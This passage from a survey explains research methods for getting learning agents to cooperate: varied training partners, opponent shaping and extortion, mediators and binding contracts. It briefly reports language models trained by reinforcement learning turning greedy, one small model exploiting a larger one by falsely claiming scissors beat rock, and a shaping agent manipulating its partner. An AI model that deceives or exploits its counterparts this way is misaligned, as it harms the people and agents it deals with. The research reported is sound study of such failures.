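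Testing a contract means training a whole group of agents under it, so Molina Concha and colleagues used a statistical search that needed only 20 trials per run. The best contract recruited all five cleaners at a tax of 4%. Harvesters averaged 49.96 under it, up from 30.27 with no cleaners, while the cleaners averaged 0.28.

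## Training agents against varied partners

A designer who trains the agents can choose which partners each one meets during training, instead of changing their payoffs through payments, fines or taxes. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google tested this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). The learning agents came to cooperate with one another, even though each learned only from its own reward and nobody paid it to cooperate.

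### A pool of learners and random strategies

Each game lasted 100 rounds. Each payoff was 1 lower than in the prisoner's dilemma above. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy picked at random.

A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew all five at random between 0 and 1. The pool therefore contained partners that nearly always cooperated, partners that nearly always defected, rough versions of tit-for-tat, and many strategies with no clear logic. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had and had to infer it from the moves so far.

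The learning agents were small neural networks that read the history of the game round by round. Weis and colleagues trained them in two ways. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the network also estimates how much reward to expect from its current position, and makes an action more likely when the result beats the estimate. The other algorithm, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is new. Here the network learns to predict how a game will continue, including its own moves, its partner's moves and the rewards. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds for each action, then chooses with probabilities proportional to

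(predicted probability of the action) × exp(β × estimated value of the action),

where β sets how strongly the estimates affect its behaviour. After each batch of games, Weis and colleagues retrained the network on all the games so far, so the better choices became part of what it predicted about itself. Cooperation emerged with both algorithms.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

An agent's best strategy depends on its partner's. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent earns the most by defecting, at 3 a round. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns only about 1 a round, while cooperation earns 2. An agent that cannot see its partner's strategy has to infer it during the opening rounds and adjust. Weis and colleagues trained a PPI agent against the random strategies alone, and it learned to make this adjustment within a single game. The network's weights stay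 fixed during a game, but its behaviour changes with the history of play. Researchers call this in-context learning, and language models do the same when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

An agent that adapts is open to manipulation, because its partner can influence what it adapts to. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, credit William Press and Freeman Dyson with discovering in 2012 how far this can go. Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the agent cooperates in 0.8y of them. Their average payoffs are then

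agent: 1 − 0.8y + 2y = 1 + 1.2y
partner: 1 − y + 1.6y = 1 + 0.6y.

The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.6 while the agent gets 2.2. Both payoffs are higher than under mutual defection, but the agent's gain over mutual defection is twice the partner's however the partner plays. This kind of strategy, called extortion, makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner while giving the agent a disproportionate share of the gains.

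Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 1.9 a round on the scale used here. When they repeated the experiment with A2C, the new agent earned about 2.25, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation.

Suppose that both agents use the 80% strategy. Each cooperates less often than the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both earn 1. If either agent starts to cooperate 10% of the time after its partner defects, it ends up cooperating in 23% of rounds and its partner in 18%. Its own payoff rises to 1.14 and its partner's to 1.27. Each agent faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so each learns to cooperate more.

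Weis and colleagues saw this when they trained two PPI extorters against each other. The agents grew more cooperative during a game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next. A2C extorters also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

In the mixed pool, playing against random strategies keeps the agents adaptive, so other learners can extort them, while games between learners turn that extortion into cooperation. Partway through training, agents of both types opened their games by trying to extort. They mostly defected once they had identified a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate. Their cooperation is therefore conditional, and a partner that never retaliates is unlikely to benefit from it.

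If this explanation is right, agents that don't need to infer anything about their partners should not learn to cooperate. To test this, Weis and colleagues gave each agent either its partner's five probabilities at the start of the game or a signal that the partner was another learner. The agents ended in mutual defection. They also ended there when the researchers removed the random strategies and trained learners only against each other, so cooperation required both varied partners and hidden identities.

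Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI training has resting points, where no small change to a network would improve its predictions of the play it helps produce. They do not prove that agents cooperate at these points, so the evidence for cooperation is experimental.

### What earlier methods assumed about the other learner

Extorting a learning agent is a form of opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what another agent learns. Earlier researchers built shaping into the learning algorithm, which required them to make assumptions about the other learner.

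The LOLA agents that learned tit-for-tat come from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner improves its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) given the two agents' current strategies, θ₁ and θ₂. A LOLA agent instead improves

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

The added term, Δθ₂, is the partner's next step if the partner simply follows the slope of its own payoff with learning rate η. Adding the term makes no difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff. In the repeated game, the agent can make cooperation more rewarding for its partner by reciprocating more strongly, so the partner's next step is towards cooperation.

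To make this calculation, a LOLA agent must know its partner's strategy or estimate it from past play. It must also assume that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself.

Lu and colleagues removed the need to assume a learning rule. Their shaping agent treats each whole game as one move in a longer game. After each move, the partner learns in its own way, and the agent picks its next strategy to maximise its total payoff over 100 such updates. In simple games like the prisoner's dilemma, the agent still sees the partner's current strategy. It discovered extortion by itself against ordinary learners, and also learned to exploit LOLA. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) similarly trained a planner over the whole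 course of its participants' learning.

Two of Lu and colleagues' agents could learn to cooperate with each other when they trained first with only ordinary learners and then, gradually, with each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explained why this helps and found the route from extortion to cooperation that Weis and colleagues later built on. Shaping agents came to cooperate when they trained in a group that included ordinary learners, but kept defecting when they trained only with each other. In the mixed group, unconditional defection is not an equilibrium, because an agent can gain by extorting the ordinary learners.

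The same reasoning explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead models a partner much like the one it faces, another extorter, so it learns to cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues had the agents look 20 steps ahead, each was in effect preparing for an ordinary learner, so both tried to extort and earned little.

Meulemans and colleagues needed two kinds of agent, one that updated often and one that observed those updates. In the newer experiment, every learning agent plays both roles. It adapts quickly within a game, so others can extort it, and its weights change slowly across games, so it can learn to extort them.

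Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, builds reciprocity directly into the learning rule. It assumes that the partner maximises its own return and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is than what the agent would expect on average from the same position. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action at time t more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

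A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier times k] × A₂(t),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ gives less weight to distant times, and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has done well recently, the sum in brackets is positive, and the agent becomes more likely to take actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and the same actions become less likely.

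The agent therefore needs its partner's advantages only during training. The extra term takes little compute, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the method as workable with more than two agents and in complex environments.

### A learning rule that every agent must adopt

A designer that can dictate how every agent learns can get a guarantee of efficiency. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, present a rule under which agents see only their own payoffs and one bit from each of the others. For K rounds, every agent picks its actions at random. If its payoff u is above a minimum it can tolerate, it broadcasts a 1, meaning "satisfied", with probability

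ε^(1 − wu),

where w is the agent's weight in social welfare and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that all agents share. Otherwise it broadcasts a 0. Whenever every agent broadcasts a 1, each adds a point to the action it has just played. After K rounds, each agent commits to its action with the most points.

The rule works because the agents' probabilities of being satisfied multiply. With n agents, the chance that all are satisfied with an outcome is ε^(n − W), where W is the outcome's weighted social welfare. Outcomes with higher W are therefore much more likely to satisfy every agent.

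One example is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs divided by 4 to keep them below 1, equal weights of 1, a minimum of 0 and ε = 1/9. After mutual cooperation, each agent gets 0.5 and signals satisfaction with probability 1/3, so both signal it one time in nine. After mutual defection, each gets 0.25, and both signal satisfaction one time in 27. When one agent exploits the other, the victim gets 0 and never signals satisfaction. In a thousand rounds of exploration, both agents would signal satisfaction about 28 times after mutual cooperation and about 9 times after mutual defection, so both would commit to cooperating.

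Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected total loss of welfare, compared with playing the best outcome throughout, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof requires that one outcome be strictly best and that ε be small enough relative to the gap between it and the runner-up. Their formula gives a conservative exploration length, which for the example above is about 120,000 rounds in a run of a million. In one of their simulated games with ten agents and random payoffs, an older method that needs no communication spent almost no time at the best outcome, even after ten billion steps.

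Unlike steering with temporary payments, this rule can reach outcomes that are not equilibria. But it does not protect an agent whose partner breaks it. Once both agents have committed to cooperating, one that switches to defection earns 3 instead of 2 on the original scale, and the other keeps cooperating until the end. The rule therefore suits robots or sensors with a single owner better than agents that represent rival firms. Kiremitci and colleagues also describe a variant in which agents see each other's actions and signal satisfaction only if they could not have gained by acting differently. This variant finds the best equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which is the joint hunt in the stag hunt but mutual defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

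### Would this work with language models?

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach should scale because large models already learn in context and train on diverse data. Their experiments used networks with 128 hidden units, which played one game in pairs. No one seems to have published a test of the full method on language models yet, but related experiments provide evidence about parts of it.

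*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three repeated dilemmas. With ordinary reinforcement learning, all of them became greedy. In the game Trust-and-Split, two players each hold a private rock-paper-scissors hand and exchange messages before claiming coins from a shared pool. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players do best by reporting their hands honestly and letting the winner take all the coins. The trained models reported their hands honestly but claimed every coin anyway.

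A model that adapts to its partner can also be exploited through conversation. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed and ran with little reasoning. The small model learned to take more and more of the coins, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, and the larger model went along with it.

Variety alone did not produce cooperation in these experiments. Piche and colleagues trained their models against both current and earlier versions of themselves, and every run still ended in greedy play. This suggests that the kind of variety matters, though it doesn't directly test the Google method, because past versions of one model probably differ much less than randomly drawn strategies do.

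Adding Advantage Alignment restored cooperation in most runs. The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded with the sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Rewarding each model with the sum of payoffs gave almost the best possible result when copies played each other, but left the model open to exploitation by a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment protected against such partners but gave somewhat lower total payoffs. When Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new model against a fixed model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model learned to cooperate. The method is still fragile. Two of eight runs became greedy, and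 training broke down in all three runs that used the same settings on Olmo, a model from another family.

The Google result also depends on both agents being able to extort. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) gave this ability to only one of two copies of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated at first, then withdrew its cooperation slowly enough for its partner to keep cooperating. The shaper ended with a payoff of 3.96 a round and its partner with 0.10, while mutual defection would have given each 1. This outcome is worse for the partner than extortion as defined above, which leaves it better off than mutual defection.

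In the stag hunt, the shaper's interests matched its partner's, and it led both to the efficient outcome. Each earned about 3.96, versus an average of 1.30 for pairs without a shaper, 90% of which settled on hunting hares. A designer could use a shaping agent as a training partner to help others coordinate, but in a prisoner's dilemma the designer would have to give that agent an incentive for mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues did this by giving the shaper its highest payoff for mutual cooperation, and every run then ended in cooperation. Both players in these experiments learned by updating their weights, but repetition can also be tried on language models without further training, as in *CoopEval*.

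Varied partners are harder to find in larger games. Five random numbers define a strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, but random text would not make a useful negotiating partner. A designer could instead search for partners that expose an agent's weaknesses, but in cooperative games this tends to produce partners that simply sabotage the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and Carroll, 2025) avoids this by requiring every partner's behaviour to be the best response to some possible teammate, and uses opponent shaping to find such partners. It is an open question whether these partners would also lead agents from extortion to cooperation.

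More capable agents might also notice when the game is about to end. In a game of exactly 100 rounds, defecting in the last round carries no penalty. If both agents know this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks behave roughly as if the game had no end, but a model that counts rounds may not. Piche and colleagues found no difference between fixed and random game lengths when training their language models, so the problem had not appeared at that scale.

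## A mediator that acts for agents who delegate to it

A designer often cannot retrain the agents or afford to pay them, but may still be able to offer them a mediator, a third party that chooses actions for any agent that delegates to it. An agent that does not delegate chooses its own actions. People use something similar when they let an app pick their route or restaurant.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If one agent instead chooses to defect on its own, it gets 1, because the mediator defects for the other. Both agents delegating is therefore an equilibrium, and it produces cooperation that a mediator could not achieve through advice alone.

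An equilibrium in which every agent delegates is called a mediated equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed in 2009 that, in symmetric games, some mediator can always make the outcome with the highest social welfare a mediated equilibrium. For two players, *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proved that voluntary commitments that depend on each other can support any feasible payoffs that give both players at least what each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include the payoffs from mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, so the outcome depends heavily on the rule the mediator follows.

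### Punishing agents that stay out

The older approach generalises the rule above. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) call it the Punishing Mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*. If every agent delegates, the mediator picks the outcome with the highest social welfare. If any agent does not delegate, the mediator chooses the delegators' actions to minimise the non-delegators' payoffs, however much this lowers the delegators' own payoffs.

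In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing a player who doesn't delegate does no extra harm to the one who does, because defecting is the delegator's best action anyway. In Chicken, the punishment can be disastrous for the delegator too. Suppose one driver delegates and the other stays out and dares. The outsider would get 5 if the delegator swerved and −9 if the delegator dared, so the mediator punishes the outsider by daring, and both drivers crash.

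Agents that are still learning try actions at random, so at least one of them usually doesn't delegate. If ten agents each delegate at random half the time, all ten delegate in only one round in 1,024. In nearly all the remaining rounds, the delegators have to punish someone, and if this hurts them too, they learn to stop delegating. The agents are therefore unlikely to reach the good equilibrium, even though it exists.

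### The Pareto Mediator

McAleer and colleagues proposed a mediator that helps the delegators and ignores the outsiders. Each agent submits an action and a choice of whether to delegate. Let s be the submitted actions, D the set of delegators and uᵢ the payoff of agent i. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator looks for the actions s′ that

maximise the sum of uᵢ(s′) over all i in D,
subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every i in D,
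and s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every agent j outside D.

The submitted actions therefore set a floor under each delegator's payoff. The table shows what happens in the prisoner's dilemma when both agents delegate.

| Submitted actions | Payoffs without the mediator | Payoffs with the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

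The mediator leaves the outcome (0, 3) unchanged because it is already efficient. It is an equilibrium for both agents to submit defection and delegate, and they then end up cooperating although each asked to defect. An agent that submitted cooperation instead would get 0, and one that defected without delegating would get 1. Mutual defection without delegation is also still an equilibrium, since an agent that delegates alone changes nothing.

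McAleer and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game, an agent never does worse by delegating than by playing the same action itself. The mediator does nothing if the agent's partner stays out, and the floor protects the agent's payoff if the partner delegates. An agent can therefore try delegating without risk, which is not true with the Punishing Mediator.

Their second proposition compares equilibria in which neither agent randomises. It states that any such equilibrium in which both delegate has at least as much social welfare as any in the original two-player game. This is true when each agent has two actions, but it can fail when they have three, as in this game:

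| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 5, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **First plays B** | 0, 2 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |
| **First plays C** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

Without a mediator, both agents playing B is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 8. With the mediator, both submitting A is an equilibrium with a total of only 6. If the first agent submits B instead, the floor becomes (0, 2), and the mediator picks (0, 10), which has the highest total. The first agent's payoff falls from 5 to 0. If the second agent submits B instead, the floor becomes (2, 0), the mediator picks (9, 0), and the second agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Switching to C has the same effects. The published proof assumes that the mediator would leave both agents at least as well off as at (4, 4), but a mediator that maximises the total may favour one of them. Both playing A was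 already an equilibrium of the original game, so the mediator neither harms nor helps the agents here.

The floor also gives agents a reason to submit aggressive actions. In Chicken, a driver that submits "dare" keeps its payoff of 5 if the other submits "swerve". If both submit "dare", the mediator prevents the crash by choosing another outcome. The three alternatives all have a total payoff of 6, and the rule doesn't determine which one it picks.

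With three or more agents, an agent can do better by staying out than by delegating. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses a game in which three agents each keep or contribute one unit. Contributions double, and all three agents share the result equally. Compared with nobody contributing, each agent gains 1 if all contribute. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. If two agents delegate to a Pareto Mediator, it makes both contribute, since that benefits them. The third agent would then gain 1 by delegating too, which is better than having no mediator, but it gains 4/3 by staying out and keeping its unit.

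### Experiments with learning agents

McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators with agents that mostly repeated whichever action had given them the highest payoff and experimented less over time. The first games had random payoffs between 0 and 1. With two players and two actions each, the Punishing Mediator could do as well as the Pareto Mediator. As the number of players or actions grew, it did increasingly worse than the Pareto Mediator, and in games with many actions few agents delegated to it.

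In a matching game, each agent named a partner, and two agents earned a reward only if they named each other. The Pareto Mediator paired up delegators who had no match, while the Punishing Mediator broke up matches between delegators and agents who had not delegated. The Pareto Mediator's advantage grew with the size of the group. An agent in a group of n that choose at random finds a match with probability 1/(n − 1), or 1/9 in a group of ten, so larger groups leave a larger share of agents for the mediator to pair up.

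McAleer and colleagues built the restaurant game from Yelp reviews. They took 300 restaurants in Massachusetts and users who had written at least five reviews, predicted how much each user would like each restaurant, and gave each restaurant a random capacity of 1 to 10. When more agents booked a restaurant than it could seat, only some of them could eat. The Pareto Mediator moved delegators to free tables at restaurants they were predicted to like at least as much. The Punishing Mediator sent every delegator to a restaurant that an outsider had chosen, so if 19 delegators and one outsider competed for five tables, each would eat only a quarter of the time.

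When the predictions were correct, the Pareto Mediator achieved almost as much total welfare as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. McAleer and colleagues then added a private taste for each restaurant, which the mediator had no data on and which mattered more than the predicted rating. The mediator could now move people to places they disliked, so its floor no longer guaranteed anything. Total welfare was still higher than with no mediator, and much higher than with the central planner using the same wrong predictions. Agents could stop delegating when the mediator served them badly, but they could not refuse the planner's assignments.

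The last test was a two-player version of the apple-harvesting game Cleanup. At the start of each episode, agents chose whether to delegate the whole episode to a mediator. If both did, the mediator played a joint strategy trained in advance to maximise their total reward. If only one did, the Pareto Mediator let both play for themselves, while the Punishing Mediator used the delegating agent to hurt the other. Agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards rose well above their levels without a mediator. Agents never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. Their average reward was similar to what they earned without a mediator, but the worse-off agent earned much less than it did without one.

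### Mediators that learn

The Pareto Mediator needs a solution to the game, or a good approximation, before it can act. Ivanov and colleagues instead trained the mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents. A simple version that maximised the delegators' total reward worked in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that had almost never cooperated without the mediator delegated to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate only when both delegated.

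In the contribution game with three agents, this simple mediator ran into the free-riding problem: two agents delegated and the third exploited them. Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. Agents that delegate must do at least as well on average as they would by staying out, and agents that stay out must do no better than they would by delegating. During training, the mediator chooses each delegator i's action to increase

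(total reward of the delegators) + λᵢ × (reward of i) − Σ μⱼ × (reward of outsider j).

The weights λ and μ rise while the corresponding constraint is violated and fall once it holds with room to spare.

The ideal mediator for three agents can be worked out by hand. If only two delegate, it has both contribute with probability 0.75 and neither contribute otherwise. Compared with having both always contribute, this lowers the outsider's expected gain from 4/3 to 1, which is what it would get by joining. This mild punishment also lowers each delegator's gain from 1/3 to 1/4, but still leaves them better off than if they had not delegated. The trained mediator came close, having both delegators contribute 77% of the time. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

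| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Mediator with both constraints | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The larger games are harder partly because small groups gain nothing from cooperating. With ten agents and contributions that double, contributors gain only if more than five agents contribute.

An agent may also stop delegating if the mediator maximises the total payoff at that agent's expense. Ivanov and colleagues added an action to the prisoner's dilemma that lets the second agent sacrifice itself, for payoffs of (5, 0). The simple mediator chose this outcome because its total of 5 exceeds the 4 from mutual cooperation, and the second agent stopped delegating. The best solution is to choose between mutual cooperation, which pays (2, 2), and the sacrifice with equal probability. The second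 agent then averages 1, the same as under mutual defection, and the total averages 4.5. The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation roughly 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%, for an average total of about 4.35.

Mediators can achieve more when agents commit for longer. In a ten-turn version of the contribution game with three agents, the constrained mediator reached 0.478 when agents could leave after any turn and 0.986 when they had to commit for all ten. A two-step prisoner's dilemma shows why. Mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in the first step, then gives each agent 2 in the second step. Mutual defection gives both agents 0 in either step. When the first agent could decide separately for each step, it delegated 1% of the time in the first step. When it had to decide for both steps at once, it delegated 99% of the time, because cooperation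 over both steps gives it a total of 1.

### Mediators that aim at fairness

A mediator can pursue goals other than the highest total reward, and may need less control over the agents to do so. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) describes a mediator that only decides which agent moves first, and aims to make the worst-off agent's total reward as high as possible.

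Moving first is often an advantage. Suppose two people want to go out together. A film is worth 2 to the first person and 1 to the second, while a ballet is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Whoever chooses first gets 2. If the same person always chooses first, the other averages 1, but if they take turns, both average 1.5.

Taking turns is not always enough, because a leader can gain by acting selfishly. In the version of Chicken that Dodwadmath and Maghsudi used, a leader that drove straight received 7 and left the other agent with 2, while a leader that braked gave both agents 6. Their mediator records past rewards so that it can favour leaders that have behaved fairly. A leader that brakes therefore gives up 1 now but improves its chances of leading again. This incentive disappears in the last round, so the mediator also threatens to move rewards between agents at the end of the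 game if the final leader acts selfishly.

The mediator achieved the fairest possible result in Chicken with both two and four agents, and came close in a prisoner's dilemma. Without the final threat, leaders could still defect at the end. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that agents converge to the fairest behaviour, but the proof assumes that everyone knows how the game works, leading is always an advantage, and each agent has a single best way to be chosen again. Because this mediator can move rewards, it has more power than one that only picks who goes first.

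### What the mediator has to know

The Pareto Mediator must be given how much each delegator values every outcome and what the other agents will do. Even then, the search can be huge, since ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations of actions. McAleer and colleagues solved the problem exactly only in small games. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator needs less information when in use, only what the delegators observe and who has delegated. But training it requires the observations and rewards of all the agents, including those that don't delegate.

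In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different information and found a natural class that can secure fair and efficient outcomes even when groups of agents could leave together. A mediator can sometimes work without knowing any payoffs. In *Sequential Commitment Games* (2015), Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz study games in which players move in turn and know each other's payoffs. Before play begins, the mediator goes through the decision points in a fixed order, asks the player at each one whether it wants to commit to an action, and then enforces those commitments.

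Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is played in turn. The second player can commit to cooperating if the first does and defecting otherwise. The first player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Arieli and colleagues prove that the mediator can guarantee an efficient outcome in every two-player game of this type by asking about each decision only after all the decisions that could follow it. With four players, they found a game in which no order works for all possible payoffs. They left the three-player case open.

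### Why agents would trust it

An agent that delegates must trust the mediator to follow its announced rule. When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can judge the mediator by its results and leave if those are poor, as in the restaurant game. Longer commitments raise welfare but weaken this protection, because an agent bound for ten turns cannot leave after a bad first turn. Hammond and colleagues warn more generally that binding commitments can make extortion easier and can prevent recourse when the stakes are high.

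McAleer and colleagues object to central planning partly because it concentrates power in one place that an attacker could target. A mediator to which everyone delegates would have the same weakness, at least until the agents noticed and left. Ivanov and colleagues ask whether cryptography could replace the trusted centre, but do not test this. Agents could also help choose the mediator's rule. Language models have already designed mediators and voted on them in *CoopEval* and in the simulated market in Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026).

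Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, replace the benevolent third party with commitments the agents make themselves. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals; otherwise, everyone acts freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and Zhu and colleagues report higher rewards than with a learned mediator. The commitments still have to be enforced, which the simulated environment did automatically in these experiments.

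## Binding contracts between agents

Agents can also make cooperation worthwhile by agreeing to transfer reward to each other. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023; journal version 2024) studies contracts that set these transfers by a rule the agents accept before play. The transfers always sum to zero, so no outside source of reward is needed. Unlike the commitments that Zhu and colleagues studied, which fix what each agent will do, these contracts leave agents free to choose their actions but change what those actions earn.

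In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract can require any agent that defects to pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **First agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now earns 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and neither pays anything. Both also have a reason to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and would get 1 without it.

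Gifts don't work the same way as binding contracts, because an agent that can give away reward during play, but hasn't promised to, keeps more by giving nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that such gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

### The contract stage and its theorem

Christoffersen and colleagues add a stage before the game in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse it. If all accept, the contract holds for the whole game; otherwise, they play the original game. A contract can also include a payment due on signing. The environment makes every transfer automatically, so an agent can still defect, but it cannot avoid the fine the contract sets for doing so.

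Their theorem states that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game has the highest possible social welfare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is still an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats. In Cleanup, for example, an agent might threaten never to clear waste, even under a contract that made clearing it worthwhile. That threat could sustain a Nash equilibrium in which nobody offers the contract. But if the contract were in force, the agent would do better to clear the waste, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

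The theorem applies when every agent can observe the full state of the game and only one agent makes proposals. Contracts must be able to depend on every state and every combination of actions. They must also allow transfers of up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount applied to each later step. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, that is 100 times the largest single reward. Simpler contracts that depend only on pairs of consecutive states are enough if the next state always shows who departed from the agreed plan.

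The proof starts from what the proposer can hope to get. Let W* be the highest possible social welfare, and let Vⱼ be what agent j would get without a contract. Agent j refuses any contract that gives it less than Vⱼ, so the proposer can get at most

W* − Σ Vⱼ, summed over the other agents.

The proposer can reach this limit by picking a plan that achieves W*, setting fines large enough that no agent gains by departing from the plan, and choosing signing payments that leave every other agent j with exactly Vⱼ. The proposer has no reason to offer a contract with lower welfare, because that would leave it with less.

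However, an agent offered exactly Vⱼ loses nothing by refusing. If it did refuse, the proposer could win it over with a tiny bonus, but any smaller positive bonus would also work. The proposer would then have no best offer, so refusal cannot be part of an equilibrium.

The proof also shows that the proposer gets all of the gain from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, W* is 4 and the other agent gets 1 without a contract, so the proposer can keep 3. It offers a contract with the 1.5 fine and a payment of 1 from the other agent on signing. Both agents then cooperate, and the final payoffs are 3 for the proposer and 1 for the other agent. This is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, but the other agent is no better off.

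A designer could limit transfers to make the split fairer, though Christoffersen and colleagues warn that this may reduce welfare. *CoopEval* also notes that contracts that can exclude inefficient equilibria can divide the gains unequally. Letting several agents propose contracts is not a safe way to fix this, because the theorem then no longer holds. An agent may steer the game towards situations where it would lose less by refusing the other's next offer, even if this lowers total welfare.

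### Learning which contracts to offer

Agents that learn by trial and error may not find these contracts. Early in training, they have not learned how to respond to a good contract, so it may produce poor results and the proposer may stop offering it.

Christoffersen and colleagues train agents in two phases, using a method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each one and how much reward to expect from it. In the second phase, that behaviour stays fixed while the agents learn which contracts to propose and which to accept. Each proposal goes to at most two of the other agents, picked at random, to make agreement easier to find.

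A contract that covered every state and action would be far too large to learn, so Christoffersen and colleagues designed a simple type of contract for each game and let the proposer choose a single number, such as the size of a fine. They compared MOCA with separate training, in which selfish agents have no contracts, and with joint training, in which one controller chooses everyone's actions to maximise welfare. The games had two, four or eight agents.

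| Game | Who pays under the contract | Social welfare with MOCA |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Agents that defect | The maximum, in all group sizes |
| Public goods | Agents that invest less than they could | Far above separate training, but below joint training, especially in larger groups |
| Harvest | Agents that pick apples where few are left | At least equal to joint training, except with two agents |
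| Cleanup | Everyone else, when an agent removes waste | At least equal to joint training |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance, to cars that let it pass | About equal to joint training and well above separate training |

Joint training isn't an upper limit, because the number of combinations the controller has to explore grows exponentially with the number of agents. In Harvest with two agents, separate training did best because the field was so large that the agents hardly got in each other's way.

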